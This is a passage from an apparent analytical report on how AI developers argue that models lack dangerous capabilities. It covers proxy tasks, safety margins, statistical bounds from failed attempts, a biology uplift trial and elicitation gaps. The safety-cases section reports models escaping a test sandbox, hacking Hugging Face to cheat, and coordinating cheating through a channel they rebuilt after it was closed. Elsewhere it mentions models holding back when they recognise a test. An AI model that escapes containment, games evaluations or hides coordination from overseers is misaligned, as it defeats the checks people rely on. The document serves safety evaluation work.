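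A model that succeeds at every prerequisite may still be unable to complete the pathway. Irregular, an AI security company whose benchmark *CyScenarioBench* is built from complete attack scenarios, notes that models commonly do well on individual tasks, such as writing code, but fail when they have to perform them in sequence or recover from their own errors. A graph of prerequisites is therefore more useful for showing that a model can't complete a pathway than that it can.

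### Proxy tasks easier or harder than the real harm

A proxy task is valid only if anyone who can cause the harm can also do the task. The simplest way to ensure this is to make the proxy task a necessary part of the real one, or an easier version of it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a threat in which an AI system supports itself financially and spreads copies of itself across the internet. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A system that can't open an account is very unlikely to be able to run a profitable business, so failure is informative, but success shows very little.

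When a test task is harder than causing the real harm, success would be alarming, but failure wouldn't show that the model is safe. Suppose testers ask a model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular web browser. Many criminals rely on published flaws that companies have been slow to fix, so a model that fails this test could still be useful to them.

Goemans and colleagues would also accept proxy tasks that are not part of the real attack but strongly predict success at it. This is riskier. A person who can't solve capture-the-flag challenges probably can't attack a power station, because people tend to learn the two skills together. But a model may learn them in a different order, or attack the power station in a way no person would, without using the skills the challenges measure.

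An easier task can also contain an obstacle unrelated to the harm. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The model failed, but according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network. Its failure was therefore little evidence that it couldn't attack the control systems themselves.

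### The safety margin

Two models may fail the same test, one narrowly and the other badly. Clymer and colleagues call the distance between what a model can do and what the harm requires its margin of safety. They suggest measuring it with progressively harder versions of a task. For example, testers could first tell the model where a security flaw is, then make it find the flaw, then make it carry out a whole attack unaided. A model that completes only the first version has a larger margin than one that completes the first two.

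The margin has to cover anything that could make the model more useful after testing, especially better software built around it. Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers will find the best software for a given task, so they want a margin large enough that future improvements are unlikely to make the model dangerous.

It also has to cover mistakes in the argument. AISI warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests and the threshold then matter more. If a developer sets a threshold at 50% when it should have been 40%, the mistake makes no difference for a model that scores 5%, but the developer wrongly clears a model that scores 45%.

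Developers can also use a margin to plan for future models, by treating a simpler "precursor" capability as a warning that a dangerous one is coming. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursor appears first and the gap in computing power between the two is wide enough for testers to notice the precursor in time. They know of no method for predicting how wide that gap will be, or whether there will be one.

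As models improve, large margins become harder to find. Clymer and colleagues think capability tests can provide strong evidence about weak models. But they expect any AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some dangerous capabilities, so an inability argument would fail for such a system however good the tests were.

### The argument for Larch

Alder Labs has planned a trial in which IT workers try to take over a simulated company network with or without Larch. To use the result as grounds for release, the lab has to defend an assumption at every step of the argument.

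| Step | What Alder Labs claims | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Larch will not add unacceptably to cyberattacks on companies | An uplift of less than 10 percentage points is acceptable |
| Risk model | The easiest serious attack is one in which an IT worker uses Larch to take over a company's account server | Larch doesn't give more help with some other serious attack |
| Required capabilities | The attacker must enter the network, steal passwords, move between machines and take control of the server | Every realistic pathway includes these steps |
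| Proxy task | The trial uses a simulated network of 30 machines | Uplift on this network is at least as large as on real ones |
| Result | The whole confidence interval for uplift lies below 10 points | Real attackers would not get much more out of Larch than the participants did |
| Conclusion | Larch is safe to release for six months, as far as these attacks are concerned | Better tools will not use up the margin in that time |

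The assumption about the proxy task is complicated here because the trial measures the difference between two groups. An easy task makes failure informative when testers want to know whether a model can do something at all, but it can hide a difference between groups. If 95% of the comparison group takes over the server without Larch, the group with Larch can't do more than 5 points better, and the claim can't fail. A network that almost nobody can take over would hide the difference too. Alder Labs needs a network that few people can take over without help but that a moderately useful AI model would bring within reach.

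Suppose Alder Labs also tests Larch on its own and finds that it often moves between machines but almost never gains control of the account server. This is good evidence that Larch can't complete the attack alone. It is much weaker evidence that an IT worker using Larch would fail, because the worker may have managed a similar server and could do the last step without Larch.

An estimated uplift of 3 points, with an interval from 0 to 6, and one of 6 points, with an interval from 3 to 9, would both pass Alder Labs' rule. The lower estimate passes by a wider margin, which leaves more room for better tools and for mistakes in the argument, so Alder Labs could reasonably claim that it stays valid for longer.

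### The 32-step network attack

AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, was a real test of inability arguments. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The AI model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the model learns whether it has completed the task but not how much progress it has made.

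The test network is easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody is defending it, it lacks common security tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. If a model still fails to take over the network, that is useful evidence that it couldn't carry out a similar attack on a real company.

Before April 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, came closest, with an average of 16 steps over ten attempts. AISI then reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps. Since three attempts reached 32, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The moderate rise in the overall average, from 16 to 22, does not by itself show that a model had completed the attack for the first time.

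The completions showed that Claude Mythos Preview, working alone with 100 million tokens and network access, can take over a small, undefended company network. This refuted the claim that the model cannot do so, and also the claim that no AI model can. It undermined the claim that a novice using the model could not do so either, since a novice who already had access to such a network could have set the model to work without adding any skill.

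The result did not disprove other claims of inability. The model started with access, so the result did not show that it could break in from outside. AISI also said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. And the completions did not show that Opus 4.6 could do what Mythos Preview had done.

A safety margin can be very misleading. On a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The network attack takes 75 times as long. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, closing a 75-fold gap would take about four years. Mythos Preview completed the attack seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

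The comparison isn't fair. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens on the shorter tasks and warned that this understated their abilities. An 80% success rate is also a much higher standard than 3 completions out of 10. But a developer could easily have made the same comparison and claimed years of safety that did not exist.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In April, a developer could truthfully have reported that Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower, but by May that was true only of the older version. The claim therefore has to name the exact version tested.

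AISI concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and RAND likewise recommends tests with active defenders. Two OpenAI models have since taken over even AISI's better-protected Zero Energy network. As models pass the easier tests, developers have to rely on tests closer to a real attack, and a model's failure on those shows a smaller safety margin.

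### Pathways that nobody foresaw

An inability argument covers only the pathways that somebody thought of. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A developer listing the threats from such models would naturally think of criminals and hostile states, but might well overlook the possibility that the models would break into another company to cheat on a test. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that AI systems may notice pathways that people miss.

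Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will miss some pathways. They argue that testers only have to be about as good at finding them as attackers and the AI systems themselves. Testers may be able to match human attackers, although testers usually have a few weeks and attackers have as long as the model remains available. The Hugging Face attack suggests that matching AI systems will be harder.

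Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring to deal with novel attacks. The developer watches for new kinds of attack after release, revises its safety case if one appears, and takes the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could occur before anyone notices, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from a safety engineering perspective in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this part of the template gives evidence for its claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two. They are right, and the problem goes beyond presentation. Good monitoring is a reason to think the developer would notice a novel attack, but it doesn't show that there is no risk of one.

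Their alternative is to look for hazards throughout a model's life, from before training until the developer withdraws it. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. The developer would keep a log of hazards and what it had done about each, and someone would take responsibility for accepting any remaining risk.

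A log like this might have helped OpenAI. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but the models recreated their communication channel within days. If OpenAI had been required to record the channel as a hazard, someone would have had to deal with it or explicitly accept the risk.

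In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are less confident that methods from older industries are sufficient. Engineers in those industries build a system to a specification and know most of the ways it can fail, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the safety case as they find new capabilities. This is especially hard for companies that build products on another developer's model, because the model may change without their knowledge.

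These replies are compatible, and together they seem adequate for harms that start small and that the developer can stop. They are much less convincing when the first incident could be a catastrophe, or when people have downloaded the model and the developer can't take it back. They also change the claim from "the model can't cause the harm" to "the developer knows of no way for the model to cause the harm and could respond in time if one appeared." This second claim depends on the model's abilities and also on the developer's vigilance, which no capability test measures.

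## How much a negative result proves

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in any of ten attempts. This doesn't prove that the model can't complete it, because a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. Testers can calculate an upper limit on the model's success rate from ten failures, but that limit is loose.

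### The upper bound after zero successes

Let *p* be the probability that a model succeeds on any one attempt at a dangerous task. The developer wants to show that *p* is below some limit. In a one-sided test, the developer assumes that *p* is at or above the limit, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the results very unlikely. Regulators of other products are familiar with this approach. For example, *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) describes a method for finding the highest safe dose of a pesticide, in which every dose counts as unsafe until the data show otherwise.

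If the attempts are independent, a model fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject an assumption that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures do not rule out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10 failures in a row, this upper bound is 26%. After 100 it is 2.95%, and after 300 it is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n* after *n* failures. The approximation is poor for 10 attempts but very close for 100 or more.

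Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the two models had been equally capable, all three of the successes would have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten by chance. Mythos Preview was probably better, but the completion counts alone are weak evidence of that.

If the model succeeds at the rate *p*<sub>max</sub>, a user who makes *n* further attempts has a 5% chance of failing every time, and so a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is true for any *n*. Even after 300 failures in testing, for example, a user who tried 300 times could still have a 95% chance of at least one success.

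Testers need to make many more attempts than an attacker would. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of success. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 1,950. To show that, the testers would need 5,841 failures in a row, about 58 times the attacker's number of attempts.

### Power and early stopping

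In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used this kind of one-sided test to judge the power of published evaluations, meaning the probability that an evaluation would support the safety claim if the claim were true. They found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability was absent had too little power at the limits their policy claims implied.

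Suppose the limit is a 1% success rate. To conclude with 95% confidence that a model's rate is lower, testers need to see it fail 299 times in a row, so an evaluation with only 100 attempts can never support that conclusion. With 299 attempts, a model whose true rate is 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, although both are within the limit. If testers instead run 473 attempts and allow one success, a model at the 1% limit still has a 5% chance of passing, but the model with a rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time.

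Most trials start by assuming that a model gives no uplift, so low statistical power can make a dangerous model look harmless. If they instead assumed that the model was dangerous, low power would mainly be a problem for the developer, whose claim of safety would remain unproven.

Testers can also need fewer attempts if they check the results as they arrive. In the sequential probability ratio test, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) sets out, they choose an acceptable success rate *a* and a dangerous one *d*. They then keep a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results are at the dangerous rate than at the acceptable one. Each success adds ln(*d*/*a*) to the score, and each failure adds ln[(1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*)], which is negative. Testers stop when the score crosses an upper or a lower boundary,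 which they set according to how often they are willing to be wrong in each direction.

If *a* is 0.1%, *d* is 1% and the error rate is 5% in both directions, the boundaries are at about +2.94 and −2.94. A failure lowers the score by 0.009 and a success raises it by 2.3, so one success cancels about 254 failures. A model that never succeeds passes after 326 attempts, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 628 attempts and allows two successes. By a standard approximation, a model at the acceptable rate takes about 390 attempts on average, a little over a third fewer than the fixed-length test. This is in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer attempts when the capability is absent.

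Testers have to decide when they will stop before they start testing. Suppose they plan 299 attempts, see one success, and decide to run another 174 because one success in 473 attempts would also count as a pass. A model at the 1% limit can now pass with either no successes in 299 attempts or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. *Safe Testing* (2019) develops statistics whose error guarantees hold even when testers use the results to decide whether to continue, which would suit testers who can't commit to a plan.

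### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several capabilities, which gives them several chances to be wrong. If a model is exactly at the limit for ten independent capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten can have only a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the limit is a 1% success rate, this raises the number of consecutive failures required in each test from 299 to 528, a fairly modest increase.

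The Simes correction is less strict because it ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies an easier standard at each step down the list. But *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026) explains that the correction's error guarantee holds when test results tend to rise and fall together and can fail when one tends to rise as another falls. Results from capability tests that share prompts and tools would probably rise and fall together, though a developer should check.

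A developer that releases a model only if it passes every test doesn't need either correction, because a model with one dangerous capability must pass the test for that capability and has at most a 5% chance of doing so. However, this rule can block safe models. If a safe model has a 74% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 5% chance of passing them all.

### How far a clean test should change someone's mind

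An upper bound shows which success rates the data rule out, but not how likely the model is to be dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how much a clean test, one with no successes, should change that probability. Kaur writes about sets of prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model, but the same algebra applies to any dangerous task.

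Let *d* again be the dangerous rate, and let the acceptable rate be some fraction *r* of it. A dangerous model fails *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ, and an acceptable one does so with probability (1 − *rd*)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio for a clean test is therefore:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-d}{1-rd}\right)^n$$

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the model was dangerous before the test by Λ₀ gives the odds after it. Kaur mostly sets *r* to one half, so the test compares the dangerous rate with half that rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on all of them gives a Λ₀ of 0.77. Someone who had thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable should then lower their estimate of the chance of danger only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

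To find the number of attempts needed to reduce the odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were, Kaur solves the same equation for *n*:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-d)/(1-rd)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{d(1-r)}$$

The number of clean attempts required is inversely proportional to the dangerous rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

| Dangerous rate | To halve the odds of danger | To keep the chance of a false clearance below 5% | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
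|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur concludes that existing prompt sets are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent attempts, finding no dangerous behavior cannot even halve the odds that the model is dangerous when a dangerous model would show that behavior in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 attempts.

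Developers can afford far fewer runs on long agent tasks. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000, which a large developer could easily pay, but 299,572 runs would cost about $50 million.

The number of attempts needed depends on what success rate counts as acceptable. A model that is unable to do a task practically never succeeds at it, so succeeding half as often as a dangerous model would is not inability. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, cutting the odds that the model is dangerous tenfold takes 458 attempts without a success when the acceptable rate is 1 in 200, but only 230 when it is zero. Testing for very rare successes still takes too many attempts to be practical.

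### When a clean test outweighs a single success

Kaur also compares a clean test with one that contains a single success. With 520 attempts and a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean test cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 1.3, while a single success raises them by a factor of 1.54, so the success is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong at a rate of about 1.33 in 1,000, and above that rate the clean test is stronger. At 2 in 1,000, for example, a clean test cuts the odds by a factor of 1.7, while a single success raises them by a factor of only 1.2. With a larger test, the two are equally strong at a lower rate, which is about 7 in a million for 100,000 attempts.

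When the dangerous rate is higher, even a single success can be evidence that the model is acceptable. If that rate is 1 in 100, testers should expect about five successes in 520 attempts from a dangerous model and two or three from an acceptable one. One success is closer to what an acceptable model would produce. It cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 6.8, while a clean test, with no successes, cuts them by a factor of 13.7. Kaur cites this case to show that a clean test can carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm, but the two results don't conflict, because both are evidence of safety.

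This reasoning doesn't apply to the claim that a model can't do something at all, because that claim allows for no successes and both of Kaur's hypotheses allow for some. Kaur accepts that a long run of failures with one method is almost no evidence about whether another method would succeed.

### Attempts that are not independent

Every calculation so far assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. People who write prompt sets tend to write a few templates and then vary the wording. If a template is poor, all its variants are likely to fail together, and 25 failures may provide little more information than one.

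A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts of AdvBench provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends that developers model the correlation directly.

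Repeating one task has a similar limitation. Claude Opus 4.6 made all ten of its attempts on the same simulated network, so even the 26% bound applies only to that network, not to company networks in general. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, shows that the number of tests needed to support a guarantee for a whole family of tasks depends on a measure of how widely the environments differ. Ten attempts on each of thirty networks would probably be stronger evidence than 300 attempts on one.

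Success rates can also vary enormously from prompt to prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to draw out a harmful answer. A small test may miss all of these prompts, but the public sends billions of queries a day and will find some of them.

Jones and colleagues get more information out of each failed prompt. A prompt that fails once may still have a 1% or 0.01% chance of working, and testers can estimate that chance by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues fit a curve to the ten highest chances and extend it to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to work. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts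 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This forecasting method improves on counting failed attempts because it can reveal danger before any attempt succeeds. But the experiments used older Claude models and simulated attackers that did not learn from their failures. The forecasts for the worst prompt were also too low 34% of the time, which would make a model look safer than it is.

### Skilled testers and stronger evidence

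A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers can learn more from a few attempts than a fixed list of prompts reveals in thousands. To account for this, Kaur replaces the success rate per prompt with the success rate of a whole testing campaign. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptable. After *n* failed campaigns, the likelihood ratio is:

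$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In Kaur's illustration, a red team has a 90% chance of success against a dangerous model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much if the dangerous rate were 1 in 1,000.

A high success rate against dangerous models doesn't by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety. If the red team has a 90% chance of success against a dangerous model and an 85% chance against an acceptable one, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than the single failed campaign in the previous example. The team usually succeeds against both kinds of model, so a failure is probably bad luck.

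A campaign counts as one trial even if the testers send a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones. A second trial requires starting again with different testers, or at least with testers who have no memory of the first. A developer that counted each of the hundred prompts as a trial would exaggerate its evidence a hundredfold.

Testers can estimate *q*₁ by running the same campaign against a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the campaign succeeds against them. Testers would need more than a few runs, because a red team that succeeds in five campaigns out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, by the same reasoning that gives the upper bound after zero successes. With *q*₁ at 55% and *q*₀ at 10%, a failed campaign only halves the odds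 of danger. If the model under test behaves differently because it recognises the test, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high for it.

### Prior confidence as a way round impossible sample sizes

Aviation engineers face a harder version of the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that airliners must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Engineers would have to run the system for about 115,000 years to demonstrate the required rate by testing alone.

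They escape by starting with good reason to believe that the software has no critical faults, because they understand its design and have checked it thoroughly. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this as a formula. Let *P*<sub>nf</sub> be the probability that the software has no faults, and *f* the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have them. The probability that it survives *n* independent uses is:

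$$P_{\text{survive}}(n) = P_{\text{nf}} + (1-P_{\text{nf}})(1-f)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If engineers are 95% confident that the software has no faults, its chance of getting through any number of uses without failing is at least 95%.

Nobody knows *f*, so conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever belief about *f* gives the worst prediction while still fitting what the engineers are prepared to assert. Most of the resulting assurance comes from their initial confidence rather than from the tests. Suppose they are 95% confident that there are no faults and then observe 1,000 uses without a failure. In the worst case, the chance of another 10,000 without a failure is about 96%. If they had started only 50% confident, that chance would be about 60% after the same tests.

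Engineers then extend the prediction in stages. They certify an aircraft once they are confident about its first few months, when few are flying, and use the experience from those months to support the prediction for the next period. An AI developer could similarly give a model to a small group of users first. But the developer may never learn that somebody used its model to plan an attack, whereas a crash is hard to miss. Developers also usually replace a model before they have built up much experience with it.

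The larger obstacle is justifying the initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for AI. Nobody can show by inspecting a large language model that it cannot design a pathogen.

A developer could point to other evidence, such as a model's small size or the failure of a slightly weaker predecessor. This evidence may justify a lot of confidence for a model well behind the leading ones, such as Alder Labs' Larch. It is much less convincing for the most capable models, whose progress has surprised the people who test them. It is also hard to justify that confidence with a safety case, because the doubts about its separate assumptions add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found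 that calculated confidence in the main claim of a large argument can quickly fall towards zero.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when tests may not be independent, a long run of them without a failure can eventually reduce confidence in a system. After enough passes, an assessor should start to suspect that something other than reliability explains the results, such as tests that are too easy or a scoring system that misses failures. For a capability evaluation, the equivalents would be a task that no model could complete, a broken tool, or a model that always holds back.

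This effect occurs when the assessor believes that the failure rate is very low but not zero. If the rate may be exactly zero, clean tests don't reduce confidence, but they can raise it only so far. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a model entirely lacks a capability, and thinks there is a 10% chance that its attempts tend to fail together for some shared reason. Under Salako and Zhao's worst-case assumptions, confidence that the success rate is very low can't rise above about 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many times the model fails. To become more confident than that, the assessor has to investigate the shared reason directly.

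### The trial with 153 novices

Human uplift trials have the same problem with rare successes, and each attempt takes far longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which ran between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

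Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing three tasks that model the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

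Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling, so a developer couldn't cite the trial as proof that the models gave no uplift.

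The trial had much less statistical power than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

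Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that combined all five tasks in the study, including two outside the main measure, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Among people who attended nearly every session, the advantage in growing cells was statistically significant (*P* = 0.025), but it would not remain so after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks the researchers had planned to compare.

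Whether the trial supports a safety claim depends on whether the claim states uplift in percentage points or as a ratio. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about 7 percentage points in the main success rate. That would satisfy a 10-point limit like the one Alder Labs chose, but the data do not rule out that the models at least double the number of people who succeed. When successes are rare, a small difference in percentage points can be a large ratio, and a doubling could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

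The result is also specific to those participants and models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more use of the models did not predict greater success at growing cells, perhaps because novices didn't know what to ask. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. Since the trial, several generations of models have appeared and people have had more practice using them.

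A trial that could rule out a doubling of the success rate would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeeded with or without AI, researchers would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance that the interval for the ratio of success rates would lie entirely below two. That is six times as many participants in total, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. A smaller trial could measure intermediate steps, which more people complete, but researchers would then have to show that progress on those steps predicts success at the whole task.

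## Whether the test drew out all the model can do

A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much novices gained from the models, but it would not have shown how much people with better preparation could gain. Every capability test has this limitation. If testers write a poor prompt and run it a thousand times, they learn precisely how well the model does with a poor prompt. *Frontier Lag* likewise argues that when published research makes a claim about a model's capabilities without saying how the testers elicited them, the claim is really about a "testing configuration".

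### What an upper bound would need

A test score is a lower bound on capability. If a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with one prompt and one set of tools, it can solve about 40% of such tasks, and it might solve more with a better prompt or better tools. Showing that a model can't do something requires an upper bound. Balesni and colleagues accept two ways to get one. Testers can draw out the model's abilities so thoroughly that its performance comes close to its ceiling, or they can estimate how far below the ceiling it is, for example from how much elicitation techniques have improved over time. Both require some idea of the elicitation gap, the difference between what the model did in testing and what it could have done with better methods.

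### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model, such as the tools that let it run commands. In 2024, a Google project called Naptime built a better scaffold for a benchmark on exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo had originally exploited 5% of the overflows. With the new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024).

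Gaps this large are less common in newer studies, but they still occur. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, such as web research and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but at the harder level the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a better scaffold. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. That matters little for a safety claim, because attackers can choose their tools as well.

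Studies of coding have found smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the specialised scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models were not significantly better than METR's general-purpose ones for either of the two models tested. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. With a fixed token budget, a model in a wasteful scaffold could therefore run out of tokens before finishing, and the testers would record a failure.

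Balesni and colleagues recommend using the best available scaffold and improving it over several rounds by finding the model's mistakes and fixing their causes. They also recommend fine-tuning, which is further training on correct examples. Testers could run the best public scaffold alongside their own to see whether they are missing anything. Even after all this, they would not know what a model could do with a scaffold nobody has tried.

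### Attempts and computing budgets

A model may also fail because the testers stopped it too soon. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
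| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large and the new ones were less than twice as big. On the medical benchmark, even a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference.

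Cybersecurity is the dangerous capability for which larger budgets have the clearest effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, had already warned that evaluators needed large budgets to understand what recent models can do. McFadyen and colleagues then found that all ten models they studied on a set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. To decide whether a model is still improving, they calculate the slope of its score at the largest budget:

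$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

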